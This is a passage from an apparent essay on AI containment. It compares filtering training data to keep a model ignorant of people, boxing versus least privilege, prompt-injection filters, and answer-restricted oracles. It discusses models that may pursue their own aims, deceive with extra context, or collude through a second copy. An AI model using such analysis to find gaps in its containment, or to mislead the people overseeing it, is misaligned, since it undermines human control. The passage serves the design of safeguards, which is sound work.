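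Being able to filter dangerous biology out of training data is little evidence that developers could keep a model ignorant of people. Dangerous biology makes up a small part of written text, so a filter can remove it and leave nearly everything else. Human motives appear throughout, from novels and court judgments to recipes, and a filter that removed them all would leave almost nothing to learn language from. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training in computer-generated virtual environments instead, which they expect to produce human models much less readily than human text and video do. Such a system would also lack the broad knowledge that makes language models useful.

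### Whom the filter is meant to stop

Boxing and least privilege can lead to the same measures, such as disconnecting a system from the internet, but they address different threats. Least privilege, as developers apply it to agents, mainly limits what an outside attacker can do after deceiving the model, while boxing limits what the system can do for reasons of its own. O'Brien and colleagues were concerned with a third threat, people who download a model to misuse it.

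What a filter should remove depends on whether the designer distrusts the input or the system. A filter against prompt injection can let through a respected textbook on negotiation, because its publisher is not trying to hijack the assistant, but should keep an anonymous file of measurements from a chemistry forum away from the planner. A designer who wants to keep a system ignorant of people would withhold the textbook, which explains how people give way under pressure, and let the measurements through, since they contain mostly chemistry. Labels such as "trusted" and "untrusted", on which masking depends, are therefore of little use for boxing, because the most reliable sources may also be the most revealing.

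Who can operate the filter also depends on whether the suspected threat is an outsider or the model itself. AgentDojo's tool filter could let GPT-4o choose its own tools because the suspect was an outsider whose text the model had not yet read. A system that is itself under suspicion can't be trusted to choose its own restrictions, and neither can a second copy of it, which may have the same aims.

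Knowledge is also harder to remove than access. A designer can cut off an assistant's access to email for one task and restore it for the next. Clearing a model's context window removes what it read in that session, but what it learned in training stays in its parameters. A designer who wants an ignorant system therefore has to decide before training begins, usually without knowing whether the system will turn out to be dangerous.

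More information can make a trustworthy model safer. Chrome's critic, for example, would be more likely to catch an order for the wrong brand of sauce if it could see the page. But a dishonest model could use the extra context to deceive, so a developer who is unsure whether a model is trustworthy can't tell whether showing it more would help.

Restricting answers to a fixed list depends much less on whether the threat is an attacker or the model itself, because the restriction works the same way whatever the model's reason for choosing an answer. Jacob and colleagues restrict their reader because an attacker might take it over, while Armstrong and O'Rourke restrict their oracle because it might have its own reasons to mislead. The remedies for false answers differ, though. A hijacked reader gives false answers only when it has read something malicious, so a developer can compare its answer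 with answers drawn from other sources. An oracle with its own aims might mislead whenever doing so serves them, and a second copy of it could give the same false answer.
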